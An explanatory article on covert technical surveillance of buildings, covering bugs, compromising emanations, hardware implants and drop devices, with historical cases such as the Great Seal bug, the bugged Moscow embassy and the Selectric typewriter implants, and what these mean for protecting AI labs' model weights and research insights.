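# Technical surveillance of buildings: bugs, leaking equipment and planted devices, and what they mean for AI labs

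## What is technical surveillance of a building, and what can it carry away?

Technical surveillance of a building is the use of devices to secretly collect speech, images or data from inside it. These devices include the familiar hidden microphone, a radio receiver in a parked van that picks up faint signals from a computer screen, and a small computer that a visitor leaves plugged into the office network. States have spied on one another in this way since at least the 1940s, and not only in embassies. In 2004 Australian agents posed as aid workers renovating government offices in Dili, the capital of East Timor, and planted listening devices in the cabinet room during negotiations over an oil treaty worth billions of dollars. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in its study of how AI companies might protect their research,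 published by the US research organisation RAND. AI companies also hold secrets that a foreign state or a rival would pay a great deal for, some in research offices and some in data centres.

All these methods are forms of *close access*, meaning collection that, unlike remote hacking, needs an agent or a device at or near the target. The CCDCOE, a cyber defence centre in Tallinn that works with NATO, defines the term more narrowly as "a cyber operation requiring the actor's physical proximity to the targeted system", which leaves out a microphone in a wall. The broader sense is more useful for a building, because someone who wants to know a research team's plans can learn them from an overheard meeting as well as from a laptop.

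Organisations are more likely to fall victim to remote computer spying than to close access operations, according to *Proximity operations in cyberspace* (2024), from the security blog Security Art Work. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists only a few that involve proximity. A remote attacker can try thousands of targets from a desk and try again after a failure. An agent has to get into or near the building, may be remembered by a guard, and may leave behind an object that investigators can take apart. Attackers accept those risks when a remote attack won't work. The US military wrote in its joint doctrine of December 2022 that an operation may require close proximity where remote access "is not possible or preferable" (quoted in Schneier on Security's *Expeditionary Cyberspace Operations*, 2023).

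Encryption is one reason spying from a distance can fail. It turns a message into text that nobody can read without the key, but it protects a typed message only between the sender's device and the recipient's, and it doesn't protect speech in a room at all. Suppose a researcher types a note to a colleague over a well-encrypted messaging service. Her laptop encrypts the note only after the keyboard has passed on the letters and the screen has displayed them, and her colleague's phone decrypts the note before showing it. Someone tapping the cable between them gets unreadable text, but a device in the keyboard can record the letters before encryption, and a camera with a view of the phone can record them after decryption. Attackers posing as janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank targeted the keyboards, installing keyloggers that recorded each key press.

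### Five parts, and a way to stop each

Any operation of this kind needs five things, and it yields nothing if one of them fails. The first is a *source*, a place where the information exists in readable form, such as a voice, a screen or a working chip. A *path* (air, glass, wiring, radio waves) carries the signal to a *sensor*, which turns it into something an eavesdropper can record. The sensor needs a *power supply*, and the collected material needs a *route out* to a person who can use it.

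The defender controls the source, so it is often the cheapest place to start. A team can avoid discussing a subject in a certain room, turn a screen away from the window or work on equipment that radiates less. But people still have to talk and machines still have to run, so no lab can eliminate every source.

Walls that stop sound, metal shielding that stops radio waves and noise that drowns out whatever gets through all act on the path between the source and the sensor, so they work whether or not anyone knows the sensor exists. They are expensive to build, and government building standards for secret rooms describe their construction in detail.

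An inspector can find a sensor hidden inside the building. Such inspections are called technical surveillance countermeasures, or TSCM. A clean result means only that the inspectors found nothing on that day with those instruments, and someone can plant a device the next morning. The need for power also helps the defender. A battery runs down, and then somebody has to come back to replace it. Mains power avoids this but ties the device to sockets, lamps and appliances, where an inspector will look. A few devices have needed neither batteries nor mains power. The bug that the Soviet Union hid in a gift to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945 ran on radio energy that the eavesdroppers beamed at it from outside.

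A suitable receiver can detect a device while it transmits by radio. If a device sends data through the office network, an administrator can notice the traffic, and if it only records, someone has to retrieve the recording. For labs that face state attackers, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list measures that address different stages of surveillance, including acoustically isolated rooms, radio shielding, a ban on outside devices in research areas and screening people as they leave.

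How many of these openings a defender really has depends on the method.

- A *bug* is a hidden device that picks up speech or images and passes them to a listener. Its sensor and power supply usually sit inside the defender's own walls, so every one of the five parts is open to attack.
- *Compromising emanations* are unintended signals (radio, electrical, acoustic or optical) that reveal what a machine is processing. The collector can sit outside the perimeter with a receiver and a generator, which leaves the defender only the source and the path to work on. TEMPEST is the US cover name for the study of these signals and the measures against them. A *side channel* is the wider idea: any physical by-product of computing, such as power use, from which an attacker can infer secrets.
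- An *implant* is a component that someone secretly adds to ordinary equipment so that it collects or transmits information. It can run on the machine's own power, and a search for strange objects will pass over it because the object is a familiar one.
- A *drop device* is a small computer that an intruder leaves inside a building and connects to its network to give an outsider access. Once it is in place the outsider works much as any hacker does, only from behind the firewall. The weak point is the network, where an administrator who knows what should be connected can spot what should not.

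### What an AI lab has to protect

*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run and adapt the model without paying to train it. A lab can keep the weights as a file on a small number of guarded servers.

*Algorithmic insights* are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include ideas about a model's design and training, methods applied after the main training run, and ways of running the finished model faster or better. They exclude model weights, raw data and anything already public. A stolen insight does not come with a working model, so a thief without chips, data and engineers may get little from it, but one who has them can use it in every later model. One of the study's examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers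 steer further training. A rival that learned the method before its publication could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

Insights range from a few sentences to a complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. They are also spread across documents, chat messages, whiteboards and researchers' heads, which gives attackers more ways to reach them. The RAND team added six attack routes for insights to an earlier list for weights, and three of them involve watching or listening from close by: surveillance from outside, surveillance from inside, and reading over someone's shoulder. A lab also holds cryptographic keys, which are tiny and matter only for what they unlock.

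### Weights against speech

A model with one trillion parameters, the learned numbers just described, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, if the lab stores each parameter in 8 bits. Copying it over a channel that carries 1,000 bits a second would take 8 billion seconds, or about 250 years. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits would halve that to about 125 years.

Speech carries far less information. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) puts the average information rate of human languages at about 39 bits a second. According to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, ten native speakers of each of 17 languages read 15 short texts aloud, and the researchers multiplied the syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. A syllable counts for less information the easier it is to predict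 from the one before. At that rate, an hour of speech holds about 140,000 bits, which the 1,000-bit-a-second channel can send in under two and a half minutes.

The figure of 39 bits a second is probably too high for a real meeting, because listeners predict the next word from much more than the last syllable, and better prediction leaves less information to send. Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, measured English audiobooks with language models that use longer stretches of context and got about 28 bits a second, or about 25 with a much larger model. He warns that published rates rest on different definitions and are not directly comparable. For unscripted English conversation, Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, found about 13 bits a second using a model given more than half a minute of the preceding talk. At that rate, an hour of speech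 would contain about 47,000 bits. Research meetings are presumably less predictable than small talk, so their rate is probably somewhat higher. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the comparison, since the estimates differ by a factor of three and the weights are more than 50 million times larger than even the highest of them.

A more serious qualification is that these rates count words in their most compact form, and sound takes more bits. A standard digital telephone line uses 64,000 bits a second, so an hour of call audio is about 230 million bits and would take nearly three days to send over the 1,000-bit channel. An eavesdropper with a channel that slow needs to convert the speech to text, or compress it heavily, before it leaves the building. A channel as fast as a phone line can carry the call audio as it is spoken.

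The table covers four targets at three speeds. The entry for code assumes 50,000 uncompressed lines of 40 characters each. 256 bits is a common length for an encryption key.

| Target | Size in bits | At 1 bit a second | At 1,000 bits a second | At 100 million bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | a quarter of a second | immediate |
| One hour of speech, at 39 bits a second | 140,000 | 39 hours | 2 minutes 20 seconds | immediate |
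| Code for a training pipeline | 16 million | 6 months | 4.4 hours | under a second |
| Weights of the trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 250 years | 22 hours |

As the last column shows, the 250 years does not apply to every route. An ordinary office network connection can run at 100 million bits a second, so a drop device that could reach the weights and send them out at that speed would need less than a day. A thief who can walk out with a storage drive needs no channel at all. The arithmetic does rule out slowly leaking a whole model through emanations or some other side channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also conclude that weights are too large for that route, while insights, and the keys or passwords that protect them, are small enough. A key is also useful to a thief who wants the weights and has already obtained an encrypted copy by other means.

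The number of bits in a conversation also doesn't measure its value. Most hours of talk contain nothing worth stealing, and a valuable remark may last twenty seconds and carry under 800 bits. The hard part for an eavesdropper is to be listening when someone makes it.

### Attackers and matching defences

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier RAND study, sorts attackers into five grades of *operational capacity*, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The 2026 study of insights uses the same scale. Each grade has a matching *security level*, SL1 to SL5, meant to thwart attackers of that grade.

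| Grade | Comparable effort | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with some security expertise | several days | $1,000 | hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | one broadly capable professional | several weeks | $10,000 | individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, or an insider | several months | $1 million | criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
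| OC4 | 100 people from a range of professions | a year | $10 million | many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | years | $1 billion | the most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

Close access depends more on skills than on budget. Some of the equipment is cheap, such as USB cables with hidden chips that give an attacker advanced access, which sell for as little as $180 and are within reach of OC1. The definitions up to OC3 describe people who know information security, and the outsiders among them start with no access to the organisation. Specialists in physical operations and in recruiting human sources first appear at OC4, along with legal cover from a state. The OC3 insider is the exception, since an employee with a badge can carry a device past the guard without specialists or legal cover. RAND estimates that the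 top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

The security levels are worded more cautiously towards the top. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most standard operations by leading state agencies, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority operations. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision from 2026, begins to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres. It takes its name and its definition of the attacker from the RAND scale.

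RAND labels the levels WSL for weights and ISL for insights, and a lab can choose a different level for each. In the 2026 study's example, a company holds its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 because it judges that attackers are more likely to target the weights.

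## How were embassies bugged, and why did it take years to find out?

Much of the public evidence on close access by states comes from embassies, because governments have occasionally published what they found in their own walls. The most famous find is a metal cylinder about an inch across that American officials nicknamed "the Thing". Soviet agents hid it inside a wooden carving of the Great Seal of the United States, the eagle emblem on American official documents. The carving hung in Spaso House, the US ambassador's residence in Moscow.

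### The carved seal

The Young Pioneers, the Soviet children's organisation, gave the carving to Ambassador Averell Harriman in 1945 as a gesture of friendship between wartime allies. *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015) dates the gift to 4 August but lists other accounts that put it in July or February of that year. A State Department photo caption printed by AFSA, the American diplomats' association, gives the date as 1948. In the usual account, the Soviet Union listened for seven years, until an American technician found the device in September 1952.

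The device he found had probably been in place for less than seven years. According to *"The Thing" and I*, a history article from the US National Security Agency, the carved seal probably sat in storage until 1949, when it was moved to the library of a later ambassador, Alan Kirk, during a renovation. The State Department's security service estimates that Soviet agents installed the device just before Kirk arrived. But Reuvers and Simons write that Harriman hung the seal in the library himself.

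The carving is consistent with both versions. The FBI (1952) took it apart and found a hollow much larger than the cylinder needed, which looked like several hours' work by a professional woodworker. The groove for the cylinder's antenna was crude, and the examiners thought someone could have cut it and fitted the device in under two hours, not counting the time to open the seal and hide the marks. They concluded that the large hollow had probably held an earlier bug, either a battery-powered transmitter or a bulkier version of the same design. They could not tell how much time passed between the cutting of the hollow and the groove. The Soviet Union may therefore have listened from 1945 with two successive devices, or only from about 1949.

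### How a bug without a battery worked

The radio beam that powered the device also served to carry the speech out of the room.

1. A transmitter somewhere near the residence sent a beam of radio waves at the library.
2. The device's nine-inch antenna caught a little of the beam and fed it into the cylinder, which was hollow and silver-plated inside. A hollow metal space of this kind, called a *resonant cavity*, responds strongly to radio waves of one frequency and weakly to others, much as a bottle sounds one note when someone blows across its neck.
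3. A very thin metal membrane closed one end of the cylinder, with a flat metal disc just behind it. Speech in the room passed through pinholes under the eagle's beak and made the membrane vibrate, so the gap between membrane and disc widened and narrowed.
4. The antenna sent part of the energy back out. The movement of the membrane made this returning signal stronger and weaker in time with the speech, and a receiver outside turned the variations back into sound.

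The link between the third step and the fourth is electrical. Two metal surfaces facing each other across a gap form a capacitor, which stores charge, and its capacitance rises as the gap narrows. The cavity behaves like a tuned circuit with a resonant frequency of f = 1 / (2π√(LC)), where C is the capacitance and L is the inductance, which depends on the shape of the metal and hardly changes. If speech raises C by one per cent, f falls by about half a per cent. The beam's frequency stays fixed, so as the vibrations move the cavity's resonant frequency towards or away from it, the cavity takes in and returns more or less of the beam's energy. Engineers call this *modulation*, meaning that the speech varies the strength of a radio wave generated outside the device.

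Published accounts give different frequencies. The FBI measured a resonance at about 1,700 MHz (million cycles a second), after its first tests gave a range of 1,650 to 1,800 MHz. *Russian Spy Radio in U.S. Embassy* (Electronics Illustrated, 1962) gave 1,600 MHz, while a history column from IEEE AESS, an aerospace and electronics engineers' society, puts the outside beam at around 330 MHz. The FBI's figure deserves the most weight because its laboratory had the device, but the laboratory had to replace the damaged membrane before testing, which may have shifted the resonance.

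The reported frequencies can be checked against the length of the antenna. Reuvers and Simons calculate that a nine-inch rod suits 1,700 to 1,800 MHz if it works as an antenna one and a half wavelengths long. Nine inches is also a quarter of the wavelength at 330 MHz, which may be how that figure arose. Some writers combined a low and a high figure by supposing that the device multiplied the frequency of the beam, for instance taking in 567 MHz and returning 1,700. This would have helped the listeners, since the faint reply would not have been on the same frequency as their own powerful beam. But an ordinary metal cavity multiplies frequencies only if it has a loose or oxidised contact somewhere, and nobody could rely on that. Reuvers and Simons therefore considered the theory unlikely. When the FBI released its report, they read it as confirming that the outgoing and returning signals had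 the same frequency.

The FBI also estimated the range, using theory from the Naval Research Laboratory. With nothing in the way, a one-watt transmitter would have worked at 591 feet, and a 900-watt one with a strongly directional antenna at 15 miles. Walls, and even the wood of the seal, greatly reduced the range. In one trial near buildings, the examiners managed about 100 feet with no wall directly in between. Reuvers and Simons think the Soviet operators worked from a nearby building, since a van parked outside for years would have attracted attention.

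### Why the searches missed it

Staff at the American and British embassies knew for more than a year that something was wrong, because they kept hearing their own colleagues on radio receivers. In the autumn of 1951 an American signals officer, acting on a tip, picked up a conversation from the ambassador's office. He sent an assistant to walk around the room announcing "this is the north corner, this is the east corner", and the signal soon vanished. Technicians later took the room apart and found nothing. A British engineer found nothing either, though he reported strong radio signals in the area while the bug was operating.

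According to the NSA, searchers ran a metal detector over the carving in 1951 and got a negative result. The FBI later found two metal nuts in the back of the seal, which held its hanging bolts, so the operator had either missed those too or discounted the detector's signal.

The bug was hard to find because it gave off no radio signal unless someone outside was aiming a radio beam at it. The operators could also hear the distinctive noise of a search and switch off the beam, which left the searchers looking for an inert piece of metal behind a layer of wood. According to the FBI's report, a search team needs its own radio beam, a source of sound and a receiver to make this type of device respond, but an eavesdropper can detect the beam and may recognise the sound. A team that wants to stay secret can use only the receiver, and must wait for the eavesdropper to switch on the beam while people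 in the room talk normally.

Joseph Bezjian, a State Department technician, solved this by searching in secret. He moved into Spaso House in September 1952 as a house guest of the new ambassador, George Kennan, and had a colleague, Sam Janey, bring in the equipment under cover of a routine meeting. After three days, Kennan dictated a fake secret memo to his secretary in the library. Bezjian, listening in the attic, heard the ambassador's voice within moments. He sent Janey in with a scribbled note telling Kennan to keep talking, then followed the signal to the wall where the seal hung. It took him about four minutes to narrow the source down to the seal. That night the two men tore open the library wall looking for activating equipment, but found none.

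The FBI and the Navy then built equipment to find similar devices, but the FBI warned that success with it should not be "accepted as assurance of security", because it detected only one of many types of bug. The FBI suggested instead that people talk inside a portable enclosure set up in a room, made of acoustic tile or heavy cloth and lined with metal foil. Such an enclosure blocks both the sound going to a microphone and the radio waves going to a listener.

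American officials kept the discovery quiet for eight years, apart from a leak to a Washington newspaper in 1953. In May 1960, after shooting down an American U-2 spy plane, the Soviet Union went to the United Nations and accused the United States of aggression. Henry Cabot Lodge, the US ambassador to the UN, responded by holding up the carved seal and its bug. The Soviets denied the charge, and their resolution lost by seven votes to two, according to *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats*, a chapter of the State Department's official history of its security service.

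By then Western agencies had copied the idea. MI5 developed a British version, and the CIA paid a Dutch laboratory to develop battery-free bugs for it. The CIA used one against the Soviet embassy in The Hague for more than six months from 1958. Reuvers and Simons report that the CIA had lost interest in such devices by 1965, mainly because they needed strong beams. The method had defeated metal detectors and visual searches, but anyone who knew to look for the beam could detect it. The Soviet services built a receiver into a briefcase to warn of such beams, so that a meeting could move elsewhere.

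### A whole building

A later Soviet operation used the structure of an office building. In 1979, after two decades of negotiation, the United States broke ground on a new embassy complex in Moscow, including a chancery, which houses an embassy's offices and secret work. According to a press summary in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, officials told the *New York Times* in 1987 that the trouble stemmed from a 1972 decision to assemble much of it from prefabricated modules, which the Soviets made at a site closed to American inspectors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) also says the Soviets made all the precast parts off-site without American supervision.

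The committee could compare Moscow with the Soviet Union's new embassy in Washington, which was being built under the same kind of agreement. The Soviet side accepted only concrete poured on the site and inspected all materials there before use. About 30 Soviet supervisors oversaw an average of 100 American workers, or one for every three or four. In Moscow, 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched 600 to 800 Soviet labourers, or one for every 20 to 40. The American blueprints named nearly every office, showing the Soviets where secret work would take place, whereas the Soviet plans in Washington marked such rooms only as "office area". The perimeter sensors and cameras that the Americans installed in Moscow soon stopped working after various "mishaps".

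The Soviets were cautious because their staff had found bugs in the walls of residences in their Washington complex. John Carl Warnecke, an American architect, told the Los Angeles Times (1987) that the Soviets took parts of the new chancery apart, X-rayed each piece of steel the night before it went up, and later spent three months moving scaffolding with X-ray equipment over the finished consulate.

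The Americans in Moscow had warnings but did not act on them. The Senate committee reported clear signs from 1979 that the Soviets were penetrating the building. The Congressional Record for 26 October 1990, republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), dates the first disclosure to 1980 and its confirmation to 1982 and 1983. Robert Lamb, an assistant secretary of state, told a House subcommittee in April 1987 that "the supervisory people knew the embassy was being bugged", according to another report in Papers Past. Even so, Soviet workers stayed on site until the summer of 1985.

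American agencies had believed they could neutralise any bugs they found, and the State Department didn't want to slow the work. That plan would have suited a device like the Thing, which the ambassador carried away in his pocket, but not this building. Lamb conceded that the strategy had fallen short because the Soviets had used the structure itself as a huge listening device, and officials who spoke to the *New York Times* said there were bugs in the steel beams. The Senate committee described a "truly massive" effort to embed surveillance devices throughout the structure. It kept the details classified, so the public record does not explain how the system worked or how well.

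Serious inspection began only after construction stopped. The technicians assumed that some of the bugs were live, so they worked in silence, around the clock. They were often in the dark and cold because the power had failed and the unfinished building had no reliable heating. Based on what they found, the committee called the building "extensively and cleverly penetrated". Witnesses doubted that any measure could make it safe for secret conversation.

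In April 1987 the committee recommended demolishing the chancery, on which about $23 million of a $65 million budget had already been spent. It described the complex as a decade overdue, $100 million over budget and uninhabitable. It also judged that removing the bugs would probably take longer than tearing the chancery down and building a new one, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Panel Urges Demolition of U.S. Chancery*. But James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary who reviewed the building for Secretary of State George Shultz, thought it could be saved at a cost of millions, according to the newspaper's *Millions Needed to Salvage New U.S. Moscow Embassy*.

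The argument went on for years. In December 1989 the White House decided to demolish the chancery and start again, but members of Congress were still weighing the options in October 1990. The building opened in 2000, 13 years after the committee gave its figure for the overrun, so the final bill was presumably much larger. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* puts the whole project at 27 years. The delay also kept staff in the old embassy, where technicians had found bugged typewriters in 1984. Two years after that discovery, a Marine guard revealed that he had helped the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, to obtain classified material.

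In 1991, after years of Soviet denials, the KGB's new head, Vadim Bakatin, confirmed the bugging by giving the American ambassador the plans of the system and a case of the devices used in it. Both American inspections and Soviet evidence therefore support the Senate committee's central finding.

### An aid project in Dili

The Soviet Union had an advantage in Moscow because it controlled the land, the factories and the workforce. Australia gained similar access for its 2004 operation in Dili by paying for the building work. Bernard Collaery, a lawyer for East Timor, said in a radio interview republished by APSN (2014) that the head of the Australian Secret Intelligence Service (ASIS) and his deputy had sent technicians to put listening devices into walls that an Australian aid programme was building in the cabinet offices.

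The targets were Prime Minister Mari Alkatiri and the team negotiating with Australia over oil and gas under the Timor Sea, according to Lateline's *'Matter of death and life'* (2015), an Australian television report. The treaty that followed in 2006 was to split about A$40 billion in royalties equally between the two countries, according to The Independent's *Lawyer acting for East Timor is raided by Australian agents*. A government that hears the other side's cabinet discuss its position can learn how little that side would accept. The devices would have been of little use after the talks, so a short operation could have served its purpose. How long they ran is not public.

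The Timorese did not find the devices. A former ASIS officer, known publicly only as Witness K, described the bugging in an affidavit that East Timor planned to use in an international arbitration over the treaty. On 3 December 2013 Australian agents seized documents from Collaery's office, including earlier versions of the affidavit. In a later filing at the International Court of Justice, quoted by the Australian news site Michael West Media, East Timor called the affidavit its key evidence. In January 2014 Australia asked the arbitrators to exclude the officer's evidence.

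Press reports long described the bugging as alleged, and the public account rests largely on one officer and his lawyer. But the account is hard to dismiss because Australian prosecutors charged both men in June 2018 with communicating intelligence information about the bugging of East Timor's cabinet rooms, according to the Law Council of Australia's *Witness K/Collaery prosecution* (2018). A government would have little reason to prosecute people for disclosing its secrets if they had invented the story.

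### The African Union headquarters

The evidence for the last case is weaker. China built and paid for the headquarters of the African Union (AU) in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012 at a reported cost of $200 million, and supplied the furniture and computer network. In January 2018 the French newspaper *Le Monde* reported that the network had been sending its contents to servers in Shanghai every night, and that there were microphones in the desks and walls.

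By that account, the AU's small computer unit discovered the transfers in January 2017. *China bugged the African Union headquarters between 2012-2017* (Opalo, 2018) gives some of the passages in English. Asia Times, summarising the French report, describes a spike in data traffic between midnight and two in the morning, when the building was empty. It adds that an Algerian team then found listening devices under tables and inside walls, and a hidden way into the Chinese-supplied computers. The AU reportedly replaced its servers after the discovery.

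China rejected the story. Its ambassador to the AU, Kuang Weilin, called it "preposterous and absurd" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018), and the AU dismissed it too, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda said it was no big deal (Africanews, 2018). *Le Monde* relied on several anonymous sources inside the AU, and the press accounts mention no published forensic report that an outsider could check. The AU's denial is weak evidence too, since the AU had a strong interest in keeping good relations with China, which had built its headquarters.

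The China Project's *China denies report of bugging African Union building* cites two scholars of Africa who said that rumours of Chinese bugging were as old as the building. The rumours may mean that people inside had seen something, but they may also have primed staff to believe the worst. CCDCOE's *African Union headquarters hack (2020)* describes a later incident, discovered in January 2020, in which hackers redirected footage from the building's security cameras, including those in offices and meeting rooms. The suspect was Bronze President, a group allegedly based in China, but there is no proven link to the earlier bugging allegations.

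If *Le Monde* was right, the microphones probably yielded less than the nightly copying of files, since files hold far more than people say in meetings. The copying was also the part that staff noticed.

### How the attackers got in and what gave them away

| Case | How the attacker got in | How long it ran | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carved seal, Moscow | A gift, perhaps with a new device fitted during a renovation | From about 1949 to 1952, possibly from 1945 | Embassy staff heard colleagues on the radio; a staged dictation then located the bug |
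| New US embassy, Moscow | Parts made in Soviet factories, and Soviet labour | Penetration known or suspected from 1979; work halted in 1985 before the offices opened | Intelligence warnings, then a long inspection |
| Cabinet offices, Dili | An Australian-funded renovation | Installed in 2004; end not public | A former officer of the service that planted the devices |
| African Union, Addis Ababa (disputed) | A donated building, furniture and network | 2012 to 2017, as alleged | Staff noticed night-time network traffic |

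None of these attackers had to break in. The devices came with something the target wanted, whether a gift, construction work or foreign aid. This also gave the attackers time to work without interruption, so they could hide the devices inside wood, concrete or a finished wall instead of under a table. A guard checking bags at the door once the building was in use would not have stopped any of them.

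The Moscow building was the only case in which inspectors found the bugs by taking apart a place they already had reason to suspect. Routine searches found nothing at Spaso House, and radio operators picked up the Thing while listening for something else. In Dili, someone inside the service that had done the bugging revealed it. The African Union's technicians reportedly noticed a problem while looking at ordinary network figures. Chance and disloyalty exposed more in these cases than sweeps did, though a staged conversation at Spaso House turned a vague suspicion into a find within minutes.

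In Moscow, most of the delay came after the first signs of bugging. In the year construction of the new embassy building began, Americans had signs that the Soviets were bugging it, but work went on for about six more years. By the time it stopped, the walls, floors and roof were in place, so removing the bugs meant taking the building apart.

These four cases are also a poor guide to how long a typical bug survives. They are public because something went wrong for the eavesdropper or because a government found it useful to disclose them. Governments keep other discoveries secret, as the United States did with the Thing for most of a decade, and nobody can tell how long an operation lasted if it was never noticed.

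## How did Soviet implants read typewriters in the US embassy?

The bugged typewriters that technicians found in the old Moscow embassy were IBM Selectrics, a standard electric office machine of the period. The implants picked up keystrokes instead of voices. Before this discovery, American officials had believed that the Soviet Union used only microphones against their embassy. Maneki (2012) tells the story in *Learning from the Enemy*, a history written for the NSA, which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones. She drew on internal reports and interviews with participants in Project GUNMAN, the agency's operation to replace the embassy's equipment and search it.

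### A warning from an ally

On 11 January 1983 the French embassy in Moscow told Paris that it had found bugs in all of its teleprinters, machines that send typed messages over a line and print incoming ones. The French magazine *Le Point* later published the message, the *Washington Post* reported (Dobbs, 1985, *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*). The embassy had installed the machines, six in all according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), between October 1976 and February 1977. *Le Point*'s intelligence specialist concluded that the KGB could read every diplomatic message the embassy sent or received. The French foreign ministry refused to comment.

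In August 1983, the NSA learned that an ally had discovered a bug and sent analysts to examine it. Maneki does not name the ally and writes only that the bug was in equipment other than typewriters. Crypto Museum's web page *IBM Selectric Bug* identifies the ally as France, based on a Russian news article, and the French dates fit. The analysts judged that only a large, modern industry could have made the components, so the Soviet Union had probably made more of them. The warning gave the Americans a reason to look inside their office machines, but it did not show them what to look for, because the ally's bug was very different from the typewriter implants.

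### Replacing everything with a plug

The NSA, under its head of communications security, Walter Deeley, planned to remove almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall socket and examine it in the United States. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984. Very few people knew about it, because the agency feared the Soviets would interfere. According to Maneki, the Soviets had a history of poisoning or otherwise injuring technicians who investigated bugs in embassies.

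Deeley gave his staff 100 days to replace the equipment. The embassy had no central inventory, and its diagrams often did not match the machines in the rooms. Staff X-rayed and dismantled each replacement before shipping it so they could later check it for changes. They packed the equipment in bags that the Soviets could not reproduce, closed the outer wrapping with microscopically marked staples, and fitted the trailers with light sensors that recorded when anyone opened the doors.

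About ten tons of equipment went to Moscow in May 1984. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets cut the power to the embassy's lift for what they called preventive maintenance, so the team carried most of the equipment up and down the stairs. The ambassador learned the real purpose from a handwritten note and told his staff they were getting an upgrade.

The embassy needed 250 replacement typewriters, but the NSA could find only 50 that suited the local power supply, so it replaced the machines in the most sensitive offices and left the rest in use.

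### The find

About 25 people searched the returned equipment at the NSA's headquarters, many of them in trailers, six days a week. They compared X-rays of each item with images of a normal one. Many expected to find a bug in the cipher machines, which encrypt messages, so they examined those first. According to one analyst, they used about 10,000 sheets of Polaroid film.

On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil in the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw circuits around the keyboard. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether the machine was bugged, since some typewriters had electronic memory that could explain the circuits. The location of the circuits, inside a metal bar that ran the length of the machine, persuaded them that it was.

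Six of the 44 typewriters from Moscow contained implants. The NSA then trained people from other agencies to inspect the machines still in use, and they found seven more bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy and three in the consulate in Leningrad, now St Petersburg. The table combines Maneki's dates with Crypto Museum's breakdown by machine.

| Bugged machines shipped | Moscow | Leningrad | Power for the implant |
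|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | 1 | | Battery |
| April 1977 | 2 | 2 | Battery |
| November 1977 | 1 | | Mains |
| February 1982 | 5 | | Mains |
| March 1982 | | 1 | Battery |
| January 1984 | 4 | | Mains |

The first bugged typewriter left for Moscow in the same month that the French embassy began installing its teleprinters, so the two operations were probably parts of one programme. The last four typewriters arrived about five months after the NSA learned of the bug in the French teleprinters. An interim rule that typewriters travel only as guarded diplomatic cargo might have stopped those four.

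### From a keystroke to a radio signal

A Selectric prints with a ball that has characters in four rows. To print a letter, the machine tilts the ball to the right row and rotates it until the letter faces the paper. Six small metal arms under the keyboard control these movements. Each key moves its own combination of arms, so anyone who knows which arms moved can tell which key the typist pressed.

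Two of the arms, T1 and T2, set the row, and the other four, R1, R2, R2A and R5, set the rotation. If each symbol is 1 when its arm moves and 0 when it stays still, Crypto Museum's tables for the mechanism reduce to two sums:

- row = 3 − T1 − 2×T2
- rotation = 5 − R1 − 2×R2 − 2×R2A − 5×R5

The rows are numbered 0 to 3, and the rotation runs from −5 to +5 steps around a middle position. For example, the key for a letter in row 2 at step −3 moves T1, R1, R2 and R5. T1 makes the row 3 − 1 = 2, and R1, R2 and R5 make the rotation 5 − 1 − 2 − 5 = −3.

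| Place on the ball | T1 | T2 | R1 | R2 | R2A | R5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2, step −3 (the letter) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2, step −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 1, step −3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The next letter along the row differs only in R1, and the letter in the next lower-numbered row differs in both T1 and T2. Four rows of 11 positions make 44 patterns, one for each character key on a Selectric II.

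The Soviet technicians replaced the six arms with copies made of non-magnetic metal, each with a strong magnet in its tip. They also replaced a support bar near the tips with a hollow one that looked the same and held the electronics. Sensors in the bar detected the movement of each magnet and turned the six movements into a digital signal. An NSA engineer who took the implant apart told Maneki that it used neither sound nor timing. When the story became public in 1985, an expert had suggested in *Discover* magazine that a microphone in the room timed the spinning of the ball.

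The implant then compressed each character into four bits. Six bits can distinguish all 44 patterns, but four bits have only 16 possible values, so some characters had to share a code. Maneki writes that NSA analysts used the laws of probability to work out how the Soviets probably recovered the text. Nobody has published which characters shared codes. Crypto Museum guesses that the most common letters had their own codes and the rarer ones shared, so a reader could choose between candidates by checking which made a likely word. The museum bases this guess partly on Maneki's phrase "four-bit frequency select word", which it takes to refer to how often letters occur. The phrase could also mean that the four bits selected a radio frequency.

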